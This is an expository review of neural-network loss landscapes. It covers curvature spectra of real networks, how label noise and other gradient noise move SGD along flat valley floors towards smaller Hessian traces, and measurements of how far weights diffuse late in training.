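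The path has to bend because the floor curves. In the model uv, the points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) lie on the same branch of the floor, but halfway along the straight line between them, u and v are both 2.125 and the loss is about 6.2. A high loss on the straight line between two solutions is therefore not evidence that they lie in separate valleys. A low-loss path shows that the solutions are connected, but not whether gradient descent would travel along it.

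### Valley lines that slope

A valley floor can also be a line of low points that still runs downhill. Lejay and colleagues study such lines in deep linear networks, borrowing the geographers' word "thalweg" for the line joining a valley's lowest points. Their "critical thalweg" contains every setting of the weights whose overall matrix fits the directions it already represents as well as possible. Any remaining error lies in directions the network does not yet use.

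Suppose the best matrix triples the first input to give the first output and copies the second input to the second output. A network with one hidden unit can represent only one direction. If it fits the second output and leaves the first at zero, the loss is 4.5. If it fits the first and leaves the second at zero, the loss is 0.5. Rotating the unit from the first arrangement to the second, with the best scale at each angle, traces a valley line that falls from 4.5 to 0.5. The line is level only at its two ends, and the upper end is a saddle point.

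Lejay and colleagues prove that every point where the gradient vanishes lies on the critical thalweg, and that each is either a global minimum or a saddle from which a descending path leads to a global minimum. The proof requires only that no input feature is a linear combination of the others. They also trained networks with 200 hidden units on random data for 2,000 steps, in 50 runs. By the last 20 steps, the weights were close to the thalweg and the loss was still falling, but more slowly, as the gradient had shrunk without reaching zero. The valley floor therefore sloped, unlike that of the model uv, where descent stops once it reaches the floor. The experiments cover only linear networks, and the proofs do not yet establish how quickly the weights reach the thalweg.

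### Curvature measured in real networks

The Hessian of the digit network above has about 40 billion entries, so researchers estimate its eigenvalues without writing it down. They multiply it by a series of vectors, and each product needs only about two gradient computations. Counting equations gives a limit of 50,000 positive curvatures for that network, but in practice only a handful are large. Between 2016 and 2020, studies of image classifiers found that most eigenvalues lie in a "bulk" close to zero, with a few outliers far above it, about as many as there are classes.

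Recent measurements confirm this for classifiers. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports nine outliers for an image classifier, the largest about 62,000 times the size of the bulk. On a quadratic loss with those two curvatures, gradient descent with a learning rate of one over the larger curvature would take about 285,000 steps to cut the error in the flatter direction to a hundredth of its starting value.

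Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, averaged the gradient over the examples of each class and subtracted the overall average. In networks trained on ten classes, the resulting ten vectors span almost exactly the same space as the sharpest directions of the Hessian. Weighted by class size, the vectors sum to zero, so they span only nine dimensions, which explains why there are nine sharp directions. The steep walls of the ravine are thus mostly the directions that trade one class off against another.

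Liao and Kyrillidis also tested whether the valley walls keep their orientation during training. Earlier studies had found that the sharp directions barely changed between successive checkpoints, but a small learning rate guarantees that result because the weights hardly move. Liao and Kyrillidis used a stricter measure, dividing the rotation by the distance the weights moved. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a two-layer convolutional network trained on photographs, only the space spanned by the nine sharpest directions was stable. In a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, the sharp directions never settled, even though the older measure suggested that they had. A straight trough is therefore a reasonable local approximation for only some networks.

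It is harder to measure whether the floor is exactly level. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) describes the bulk as numerically indistinguishable from zero and groups the small values around zero together because the estimates cannot separate them. Such a method cannot distinguish a curvature of zero from one a million times smaller than the largest, although gradient descent would eventually make progress in the second case.

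Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, looked much further into the bulk. They trained a language model with about 168 million weights on 3 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and measured curvatures spanning six orders of magnitude. The spectrum often split into a head of large values, whose size depended on the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and a long tail that followed a power law. The tail was the same at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024. A ravine like this has no clear boundary between walls and floor, and its directions gradually get flatter. The model also had about 18 training tokens per weight, which is too many to fit exactly, so a level floor should not be expected.

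Meterez and colleagues also tested how long an estimate of the local curvature stays accurate as training continues. They replaced the loss at a checkpoint with a quadratic approximation, trained on that, and compared the result with the original run. At batch size 64, a quadratic fitted 20% of the way through training predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for only the next 0.3% of the training budget. A quadratic fitted 90% of the way through did so for the next 8.4%, so one set of curvatures describes the loss for much longer late in training.

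At the largest scale, Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights and found very large negative eigenvalues. The loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvectors, so the model is not at a minimum of the loss on the Wikipedia articles they used. They do not know what OpenAI trained the model on, and call the result only indicative. It is still a reason not to assume that large language models have a zero-loss valley floor.

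### Where the useful progress happens

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that during SGD the gradient soon lies almost entirely within the few sharpest directions of the Hessian. They suggested that learning might also take place there, in which case training could ignore nearly all the other directions, which are almost flat.

*Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2024) tested the idea by removing parts of each update. The experiments used three small networks: a fully connected one trained on 5,000 images of digits, a convolutional one trained on 5,000 photographs, and a two-layer transformer trained on 1,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. All three were trained with a batch size of 50 and a small, constant learning rate. The "dominant" directions were the sharpest ten for the image tasks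 and the sharpest two for the sentences, matching the number of classes.

Once a running average showed that the dominant part made up more than 95% of the gradient's length, Song and colleagues switched to one of two altered versions of SGD, recomputing the dominant directions at every step. When they kept only the dominant part of each update, the training loss stopped falling and, over a long run, rose slowly. When they kept only the small remainder, the loss fell as fast as under ordinary SGD. The effect is not confined to the end of training, since the convolutional network had reached only about 53% training accuracy at the switch and the transformer 69%.

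The gradient points mostly across the ravine because the walls are steep and gradient noise keeps pushing the weights off the floor. Song and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the weights are close to the floor, but the slope is 10 across it and 0.5 along it, so 99.9% of the gradient's length points across. Following that part returns the weights to the floor, and the next noisy step knocks them off again. When Song and colleagues switched the digit network to exact gradients, the share of the gradient in the dominant directions quickly fell to nearly zero. When they switched back to SGD, it returned. An exact gradient restricted to the dominant directions hardly moved the weights at all, which is consistent with a network already at the bottom of the valley.

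The loss kept falling in the remaining directions, so the valley floors in these experiments sloped. Song and colleagues studied the training loss and left the implications for generalisation to later work.

Two follow-ups support the finding but also show its limits. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the dominant part from the first step. On 5,000 photographs, test accuracy often matched or exceeded that of SGD, but training frequently diverged early at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) instead scaled the two parts separately after 4,000 steps of ordinary training. Smaller updates in the sharp directions made the loss curve smoother, and the updates in the other directions did most to lower the loss.

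*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" to mean the directions in which a small change to the starting weights survives training almost unaltered. Training barely moves the weights in these directions, and the paper reports that training restricted to them makes no progress. This doesn't contradict the account above, because the bulk of the Hessian is defined differently. It contains the directions of low curvature, and SGD can make most of its progress in them.

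### Level, wide and generalising

People often call a solution "flat" without saying which of three properties they mean, and none of the three guarantees another. The valley floor is level if the loss does not change along it, and wide if the curvature across it is low. The solution generalises if its test loss is low.

In the model uv, the whole valley floor is level. It is much wider at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, than at (10, 0.1), where the curvature is 100, but the test loss is the same at both points. Lejay and colleagues recall that Dinh and colleagues objected to flatness as an explanation of generalisation because rescaling the layers can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction.

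In the model px + qy, the floor p + q = 2 is level, and the curvature across it is 2 at every point, so it is equally wide everywhere. The test loss still varies along it. Boursier and colleagues prove that the weights drift along the floor towards a smaller norm, but they note that their theorem makes no assumption about how the data arise and does not by itself imply that the test loss falls.

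## How gradient noise moves the weights along a flat floor

Gradient descent stops once it reaches an exactly level floor, but SGD can keep moving because gradient noise may keep pushing the weights off the floor. These pushes average out to zero, and the kind of noise that theorists have studied most pushes the weights only across the ravine. Even so, this noise can slowly and steadily move the weights along the floor in a predictable direction.

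### Why the pushes do not cancel

The loss ½h(y)x² describes a straight ravine, where x is the position across it and y the position along it. The floor is the line x = 0, and it is flat because the loss there is zero for every y. The curvature across the floor is h(y). If h(y) = 1 + y², the ravine is widest at y = 0 and narrows in both directions.

The slope of this loss in the y direction is yx², which is zero on the floor, where x = 0. At y = 1, the slope is 0.01 at both x = 0.1 and x = −0.1, because x is squared. At a fixed distance from the floor, on either side, the loss is lower where the ravine is wider, so each time noise pushes the weights off the floor, gradient descent moves them a tiny distance towards the wide part. The pushes to the left and right cancel, but these movements along the floor add up.

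The speed depends on how far from the floor the noise keeps the weights. Suppose the noise adds a random number with standard deviation s to the slope in the x direction at every step. This adds η²s² to the variance of x. Meanwhile the walls multiply x by 1 − ηh, which removes a share of about 2ηh of the variance. The two effects balance when the variance of x is ηs²/(2h), which is of order η. The average slope along the floor is this variance times ½h′, where h′ is the rate at which the curvature changes along the floor. A gradient step multiplies the slope by −η, so on average the weights move along the floor by

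−η²s²h′/(4h)

per step. A velocity of order η² means that the weights need of order 1/η² steps to travel a visible distance, whereas they reach the floor in of order 1/η steps. Reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the fall ten times as long and the movement along the floor a hundred times as long.

The same argument works for other smooth losses. At a small displacement Δ from a point w on the floor, the gradient is approximately

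∇L(w + Δ) ≈ HΔ + ½∇³L[Δ, Δ],

where H is the Hessian and ∇³L holds the rates at which the curvatures change. The first term is the push back from the walls, and it averages to zero because Δ does. The second term is quadratic in Δ, so it does not average to zero, and nothing opposes the part of it that points along the floor. Mathematicians call the motion across the floor an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards the centre that grows in proportion to the distance.

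Label noise makes the result simpler. At each step the training program adds a fresh random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to the target. The error in the gradient is that number times the gradient of the model's output. On the floor, the squared length of the output's gradient equals the curvature h, so s² = σ²h. Because s² is proportional to h, h cancels, and the variance of the weights' position is ησ²/2 in every steep direction. The velocity becomes −η²σ²h′/4. When there are many steep directions, their contributions add, so the weights drift towards a smaller sum of curvatures, which is the trace of the Hessian.

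### The model uv with a noisy target

The model with weights u and v allows an exact check. With label noise, the target at each step is 1 + ξ, where ξ is the random number. The noisy residual is r = uv − 1 − ξ, and it simply takes the place of uv − 1 in the rule for how a step changes u² − v²:

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, points out that this identity holds at every step, regardless of the noise. It also explains why the weights stop moving along the floor when there is no noise. As the weights approach the floor, r shrinks geometrically, so the sum of r² over all steps is finite. In the noiseless run from u = 4 and v = 0.35 with η = 0.01, u² − v² fell by only about 0.005% in total. Label noise with σ = 0.1 keeps r² at about 0.01 on average, which lowers u² − v² by another 0.005% every 50 steps or so, as long as training continues.

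At these settings each step removes on average about one millionth of u² − v², so this quantity falls by a factor e, to 37% of its value, in about a million steps. The weights reached the floor from the same starting point in about 30. The table starts the count at the floor point u = 4, v = ¼ and uses the rate η²σ²:

| Steps along the floor | u | v | u² − v² | Curvature across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
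| 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 15.94 | 16.06 |
| 1 million | 2.46 | 0.41 | 5.86 | 6.20 |
| 2 million | 1.60 | 0.63 | 2.16 | 2.94 |
| 3 million | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| 5 million | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 2.00 |

This would barely be visible in a plot of the training loss. The average loss, measured against the true target, falls from about 0.0004 at the start of the table to 0.00005 at the end.

Geometrically, the weights drift because gradient flow follows hyperbolas on which u² − v² is constant, while a noisy step follows a straight line tangent to one of them. The tangent lies entirely on the side where u² − v² is smaller. The weights then descend the wall along a slightly different hyperbola, which meets the floor at a slightly flatter point. This happens whichever wall the noise pushed the weights up.

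The rate η²σ² is accurate only for small learning rates, because r also includes the weights' fluctuations about the floor. These fluctuations multiply the rate by 2/(2 − ηh), where h is the curvature across the floor. For η = 0.01, the factor is 1.09 at u = 4 and 1.01 at the balanced point u = v = 1. For η = 0.1, just below the stability limit of 0.12 at u = 4, the factor there is about 5. Hofmann simulated the model near the balanced point for noise levels from 0.01 to 0.08, and the measured rates agreed well with the corresponding formula below that point's stability limit. Above that limit, the weights oscillate between the walls and drift even without noise.

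The drift moves the weights to a wider part of the ravine, but no movement along this floor changes the test loss.

### From a local result to the whole path

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, found this drift in general networks trained with label noise. The drift depends on the squared length of the gradient of the model's output, averaged over the training examples. This is u² + v² for the model uv, and on the zero-loss set it equals the trace of the Hessian up to a constant factor. They proved that near any point that fits the training data exactly, SGD with label noise moves away if a small shift along the floor would lower this quantity to first order. Otherwise the weights stay nearby.

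Their matrix-sensing experiment shows that the drift can reduce the test loss. The target was a 100 × 100 symmetric matrix of rank 5, and the training data were 2,500 random weighted sums of its entries. A symmetric matrix of this size has 5,050 independent entries, so many matrices fit the data. The model was UUᵀ, with U starting as the identity matrix. The training error quickly converged to zero with or without label noise. Without label noise, the test error levelled off at a high value, but with noise it also converged to zero, much later than the training error and on a time scale proportional to 1/η².

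Label noise helped because it lowers the trace of the Hessian. For random measurements, this trace is on average 202 times the sum of the squared entries of U, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues of UUᵀ. Minimising that sum under the constraints set by the measurements is a well-known way to find a low-rank matrix. Blanc and colleagues did this calculation only for the average over measurements and relied on the experiment for the rest.

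They also trained two-layer ReLU networks to fit a handful of points on a curve. Without label noise, the fitted curves passed through all the points but wiggled between them, in a way that depended on the starting weights. In one run with label noise, the network first reached almost zero training error and then, over a much longer period, moved to a simpler curve, with a length of about 4.3 against 5.2 without noise.

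The effect disappears when a network has only one layer of trainable weights. The output is then linear in the weights, so the Hessian is the same everywhere and no part of the floor is flatter than another. For example, if the model px + qy is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, every noisy step changes p and q by the same amount, so p − q never changes. Label noise moves the weights back and forth across the floor p + q = 2 but cannot move them along it from p = 3, q = −1 to p = 1, q = 1, where the test loss is much lower.

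The theorem of Blanc and colleagues covers only a short part of the path. Over η^−1.6 steps, the weights move a distance of order η^0.4, which tends to zero as the learning rate η shrinks. For η = 0.0001, that is a distance of about 0.025 in about 2.5 million steps, whereas 1/η² is 100 million steps.

In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) joined many such stretches together to prove that SGD with label noise comes close to a point where the slope of the loss plus λR is nearly zero. Here λ is ησ²/B rather than the weight decay, B is the batch size, and R is a penalty on curvature. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. For larger ones, it penalises large curvatures more heavily, and its slope contains the same factor 2/(2 − ηh) as the model uv. Because λ is proportional to 1/B, label noise moves the weights a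 hundred times more slowly with a batch of 100 than with a batch of one, at the same learning rate.

Damian and colleagues then tested whether label noise could improve networks that generalised poorly. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They started from two solutions. Gradient descent on the full training set produced the first, which had 76% test accuracy. For the second, they made the network memorise random labels and then trained it on the true ones, which gave 100% training accuracy but only 48% test accuracy. They continued training from both with a batch size of 256, randomly replacing each label with probability 0.2. From the first start, the network reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and from the second it came within 1% of it. Test accuracy was strongly correlated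 with the trace of the Hessian, rising as the trace fell.

The experiment shows that noisy labels can lead a network out of a poor solution. It doesn't isolate the drift along a level floor, because it used cross-entropy loss, whose floor is not level when the labels are clean. The correlation with the trace also doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement.

In the same year, Li and colleagues described the whole path over 1/η² steps, using a 1991 theorem by Katzenberger about random processes that a strong force holds close to a surface. They sped up time by a factor of 1/η² and let the learning rate tend to zero. The weights then stay on the floor and follow an equation that depends only on the loss and on the noise there. For label noise the equation contains no randomness at all. One unit of the sped-up time moves the weights by

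−¼ × σ² × (slope of the trace of the Hessian along the floor).

The factor ¼ comes from their formal result. Their introduction gives an informal version with ½, because it takes the variance across the floor to be η instead of η/2. The model uv confirms the ¼. With that factor, the formula predicts that u² − v² falls by a fraction η²σ² per step, which matches the exact identity, while ½ would make it fall twice as fast. Damian and colleagues' penalty also gives ¼ in the limit of small learning rates.

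Li and colleagues applied their analysis to a linear model in which each coefficient is a difference of squares, w = u² − v². Label noise makes the weights drift towards a smaller sum of all the u² + v². For a fixed w, the smallest value of u² + v² is |w|, reached when u or v is zero. The drift therefore favours solutions with a small sum of |w|, which tend to have few non-zero coefficients. Li and colleagues proved that when only κ of the d input features matter, SGD with label noise can recover the true coefficients from on the order of κ ln d examples, starting from almost any weights.

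Gradient descent without noise needs on the order of d examples to generalise if the starting weights are very large, because it then fits the data while hardly moving. With 10,000 features and 1,000 examples, its expected test loss is at least 90% of the loss from always predicting zero. The theorem for label noise requires the learning rate η to be below an unspecified value and the number of steps to equal an unspecified constant divided by η², so it gives no practical estimate of how long to train.

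### Noise along the floor, and noise that dies out

Ordinary SGD has mini-batch noise, which comes from its random batches, but no label noise. With squared loss, the gradient for one example is its residual, the output minus the target, times the gradient of the output for that example. On a zero-loss floor the model fits every example, so all the residuals and gradients are zero and ordinary SGD stops moving the weights. Label noise still moves them because it leaves a residual of size σ even when the fit is perfect. Its pushes point across the ravine, since the output gradients on the floor all do.

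Plain SGD therefore stops on a zero-loss floor, just as gradient descent does. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes the same thing in networks that learn a set of input-output patterns one after another. Without label noise, the random movement associated with a pattern dies out once the network has fully learned it. With label noise it persists. Damian and colleagues make the point about their poor starting solutions, where mini-batch SGD would stay put because both the gradient and its noise vanish. (With cross-entropy this is only approximately true.)

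A true random walk along the floor requires noise that points along it. The simplest case is equal, independent noise added to the gradient of every weight. In Li and colleagues' limit, the part of the noise that points along the floor becomes a random walk, while the part that points across the floor averages out except for a second-order drift along the floor. With equal noise on every weight, this drift lowers the product of the non-zero curvatures, not their sum.

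In the model uv, suppose u = 4, v = ¼ and η = 0.01, and both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 10,000 steps, the drift from label noise lowers u² − v² by about 0.16, while the diffusion from equal noise on both weights typically changes it by about 0.8, in either direction. Over a million steps, the drift lowers it by about 10, and runs with different random numbers differ by only about 0.1%. The diffusion typically changes it by about 8, and the size and sign of the change still differ from run to run.

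Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, show that some kinds of noise move the weights along the floor much faster than label noise does. This happens when averaging over the noise changes the loss. Suppose the training program adds a random number with standard deviation σ to each weight before it computes the gradient. On the floor of the model uv, this raises the average loss from zero to about ½σ²(u² + v²), so the floor now slopes and the weights move down it. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, u² − v² falls by a factor of e in about 5,000 steps, 200 times as fast as with label noise.

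Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step, generally belongs to this faster class. Label noise only adds a constant to the average loss, because (uv − 1 − ξ)² averages to (uv − 1)² + σ². The floor therefore stays level, so the weights move along it only through the slower second-order drift.

| Noise | Direction on a zero-loss floor | What the weights do | Steps needed, in order of magnitude |
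|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch noise, squared loss | None, because it vanishes | Stop | No movement on either time scale below |
| Label noise | Across | Drift towards a smaller trace of the Hessian | 1/(η²σ²) |
| Equal noise on every weight's gradient | Across and along | Random walk with a drift | 1/(η²σ²) |
| Noise in the weights themselves, dropout | Depends on the method | Run down a slope that the noise creates | 1/(ησ²) |

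In the limit of small learning rates, Shalova and colleagues found that mini-batch noise does not move the weights along the floor on either time scale. They concluded that SGD needs some additional noise for movement along the floor to improve the solution.

Mini-batch noise can still act like label noise when the model cannot fit all the examples. Suppose the model uv has two training examples, both with input 1, and targets 0.9 and 1.1. No setting of the weights fits both, and the lowest average loss is 0.005, on the curve uv = 1. SGD that picks one example at a time takes exactly the same steps as with label noise of size 0.1, so it drifts towards u = v = 1. For this reason, Blanc and colleagues suggest that the drift might occur without added noise whenever the data are hard enough to fit. However, when the loss stays above zero, mini-batch noise need not be proportional to the Hessian.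 Damian and colleagues construct an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles endlessly, which would be impossible if it were steadily lowering a fixed measure of sharpness.

### When the noise or the optimiser is different

The drift towards a smaller Hessian trace depends on label noise being the same size for every output. *Learning the identity* (2026) trained two-layer linear networks without weight decay to copy a two-dimensional input, with label noise of variance λ on one output and 2 − λ on the other. In the direction with less noise, one layer shrank the signal and the next enlarged it. The factors settled near λ^¼ and λ^−¼, which are 0.1 and 10 for λ = 0.0001. The trace is smallest when neither layer changes the size of the signal, so the unequal noise moved the weights away from the flattest solution. When λ was zero there was no resting point, and theory predicts that one layer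 shrinks towards zero in the noiseless direction while the other grows without limit.

The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) likewise treats the preference for flatter or simpler solutions as a property of particular models, and warns against reading it as a universal drift towards the flattest minimum.

*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) extends the theory to Adam. Adam also takes on the order of 1/η² steps to move along the floor under label noise, but it lowers a different quantity, the sum of the square roots of the individual weights' curvatures. Curvatures of 4 and 0 have the same sum as curvatures of 2 and 2, but the square roots add up to 2 for the first pair and about 2.8 for the second. Adam therefore tends towards solutions in which a few weights have all the curvature.

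In experiments with the model w = u² − v², Adam recovered sparse coefficients from less data than SGD did. It had no such advantage at recovering low-rank matrices with several layers of factors, probably because low rank does not mean that few individual weights matter. The theory assumes that Adam's running average of squared gradients changes slowly, at a rate of order η² per step. In the model uv, the difference between Adam and SGD disappears because u² + v² and |u| + |v| are both smallest at the same point on the valley floor, u = v = 1.

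Most of the exact results concern models with one hidden unit, or with a separate pair of weights for each feature. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed a wide network with two trainable layers. For each hidden unit, the squared length of its incoming weights minus the square of its outgoing weight corresponds to u² − v². Label noise keeps the outgoing weights fluctuating, which steadily shortens the incoming ones. They proved that every unit moves appreciably away from its starting weights within a time proportional to 1/(η²σ²), and that this time gets shorter as the network gets wider. After that, the units turn towards the true solution.

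They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels replaced at random, without momentum or weight decay. Test accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with clean labels. The networks trained on noisy labels also kept more of their accuracy when a given share of their weights was removed.

The time scale 1/η² does not hold for a common type of network, in which normalisation layers make the output depend on the direction of the weights but not their overall size. *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2022) points out that with weight decay such a network has no minimum, because shrinking the weights always lowers the total loss. The usual theory does not apply because it assumes a floor made of minima.

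Noise makes the weights longer and decay makes them shorter, until their squared length settles at a value of order √(η/λ), where λ is now the weight decay. Longer weights turn less at each step, so the effective learning rate for the direction is about η divided by the squared length, which is √(ηλ). The network needs 1/(ηλ) steps, the inverse square of this rate, to settle into its long-run behaviour. In one of their experiments on CIFAR-10, with η = 0.8 and λ = 0.0005, that is 2,500 steps. Their proof that the long-run behaviour does not depend on the starting weights assumes that the noise acts in every direction along the floor and never vanishes there. Mini-batch noise does not have this property when a network fits every example exactly.

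## How far the weights travel once the loss has levelled off

Researchers can look for drift and diffusion in real networks by saving the weights during training and measuring how far they have moved.

### Reading the exponent

Researchers usually measure how far the weights have moved by their squared distance from a reference point, calculated by summing the squared change in each weight. The reference point can be the initial weights or the weights at the end of an earlier run. It can also advance with training, in which case researchers average the squared distance over many starting points and call the result the mean squared displacement.

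If the squared distance after k steps is proportional to k^c, plotting it against k on logarithmic axes gives a straight line of slope c. Steady drift gives c = 2 and ordinary diffusion gives c = 1. Physicists call movement with any other exponent anomalous diffusion, with "superdiffusion" for values above 1 and "subdiffusion" for values below 1. Logarithmic growth is slower than any positive power of k.

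| Movement | Squared distance after k steps | Distance after 10,000 steps, compared with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | proportional to k² | 100 times |
| Ordinary diffusion | proportional to k | 10 times |
| Subdiffusion with exponent 0.5 | proportional to √k | 3.2 times |
| Logarithmic growth | proportional to (log k)² | 2 times |

Ravines can produce subdiffusion without any unusual noise. In a direction with curvature h, noise spreads the weights for about 1/(ηh) steps, until the walls stop the squared distance from growing. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, as with label noise, this limit is the same in every steep direction, but flatter directions take longer to reach it. Suppose there are ten times as many directions for every hundredfold drop in curvature. A hundred times as many steps then lets ten times as many directions reach the limit, so the squared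 distance grows tenfold and the exponent is 0.5. The language model that Meterez and colleagues measured had a gradual spread of curvatures, though not necessarily with these proportions.

### Movement in image classifiers

In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) measured how far the weights of ResNet44, an image classifier, moved from their initial values as it learned CIFAR-10 at a high learning rate. At every batch size, the distance grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps added about as much distance as going from 100 to 1,000.

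They explained this with a random landscape in which the weights must cross a barrier of height proportional to d to travel a distance d. The time needed to climb a barrier grows exponentially with its height, so the distance covered grows as the logarithm of time. As a check, they moved the initial weights by random amounts in 1,000 random directions, and the typical change in loss was proportional to the distance, as it should be in such a landscape.

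"Train longer, generalize better" concludes that training with large batches generalises worse because it takes fewer steps. ResNet44 reached a validation accuracy of 92.8% with batches of 128 and 86.1% with batches of 4,096. A larger learning rate and a change to the normalisation raised the large-batch accuracy to 90.5%, and matching the number of steps then raised it to 93.1%. This is good evidence that the number of steps matters, but it does not show that the distance travelled caused the improvement.

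The weights can grow logarithmically without barriers or noise. In later work that Hoffer and colleagues cite, Soudry and colleagues proved that in a simple classifier with perfectly separable data, the weights grow as log t in one fixed direction.

Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, trained a smaller network, ResNet-14, on CIFAR-10 for 24,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1,024. For about the first 21,000 steps, the weights' mean squared displacement over longer intervals grew with an exponent above 1. After that the exponent was 0.78, and the weights' movement was still subdiffusive in a run ten times as long.

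Chen and colleagues attribute the early superdiffusion to occasional large jumps across a rough, fractal-like landscape. Their evidence is that the mini-batch gradients include far more extreme values than a bell curve would. But at a learning rate of 0.001, the exponent was 2 for the first 5,000 steps, as it would be in steady descent. A mixture of drift and ordinary diffusion also gives exponents between 1 and 2, so superdiffusion alone is not evidence of jumps.

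Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, took five standard image classifiers whose performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had already converged, and trained them for ten more passes through the data. The weights kept moving nearly the same distance at each step, and their squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of steps. In ResNet-18, changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum could alter the exponent enough to shift the motion from one kind of diffusion to another.

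A larger learning rate lowered the exponent. Kunin and colleagues explain this with a model in which the loss is quadratic and the noise is proportional to its curvature. With momentum, the weights oscillate in steep directions, so later steps partly undo earlier ones. In flat directions, the weights keep moving the same way for longer. By their formula, oscillation begins at a curvature of about 26 for their default learning rate of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9. Raising the learning rate to 0.001 lowers that threshold to about 2.6, so more directions oscillate.

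Their model also predicts that the weights spread equally far in every steep direction. They checked this in ResNet-18 by plotting the path of its weights along the steepest and the thirtieth-steepest directions. The curvature was about six times as large in the steepest direction, but the weights spread about equally far along both.

### Less spread in flatter directions

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, separated the weights' movement by direction. Their main network had two hidden layers of 50 units and learned MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Once the loss was changing only slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for ten more passes through the training data. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the weights vary most.

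The weights drifted steadily along the first principal component and followed random walks along the others. Feng and Tu also measured the loss along the first component and found a slope. Moving down it widened the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong classes, which lowers a classification loss. The slope matters because principal component analysis can give an impression of drift even without one. Over a limited time, a pure random walk in many dimensions also seems to move steadily along its first component, which holds about 61% of the variance.

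For each of the other directions, the flatness F is the width of the region where the loss stays below about 2.7 times its value at the solution. The variance of the weights was roughly proportional to F^−4, so a direction twice as wide had about one sixteenth of the variance. A particle jostled equally in all directions would eventually spread further where the valley is wider. The weights spread less there because gradient noise is weaker in flatter directions.

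This does not necessarily contradict the equal spread in ResNet-18. The spread can be equal only once it has reached its limit in each direction, and Feng and Tu argue that their network needed a long time to get there because its loss was so small. Over a short period, the variance reflects how quickly the weights spread, not how far they will eventually go. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the early variance is proportional to F^−2, as their theory also predicts. They attribute the difference between −2 and the measured −4 to approximations in the theory.

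### Diffusion through a porous landscape

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) compares the weights during SGD to water seeping through soil, which spreads slowly because it has to go around obstacles and out of dead ends. The pores are regions of low loss, and the weights diffuse through them.

Their theory describes the landscape with the local learning coefficient. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value is proportional to ε raised to this coefficient. For one weight with loss x², the region has a width proportional to √ε, so the coefficient is ½. For x⁴ it is ¼, and adding a level direction does not change the coefficient. The model uv has one steep and one level direction, so its coefficient is ½ everywhere on its floor.

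The volume the walk visits in t steps is proportional to t raised to half the spectral dimension. A relation from the physics of porous materials then implies that the squared distance grows as a power of t, with an exponent equal to the spectral dimension divided by the local learning coefficient. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that this ratio can't exceed 1 late in training if the learning rate is small.

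Three small language models, with 1, 15 and 33 million weights, were trained for another 1,000 steps on the short stories they had already learned. Three image classifiers were fine-tuned on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using SGD for the last 2,000 steps.

| Network | Local learning coefficient | Spectral dimension | Exponent of squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.67 |
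| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.63 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | 72.1 | 0.57 | 0.008 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.008 |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

The largest language model diffused almost normally, while the image classifiers hardly moved. With an exponent of 0.008, ten times as many steps increase the squared distance by only about 2%. An exponent this small can also occur when earlier training has taken the weights far from the reference point, because later steps add little to the total.

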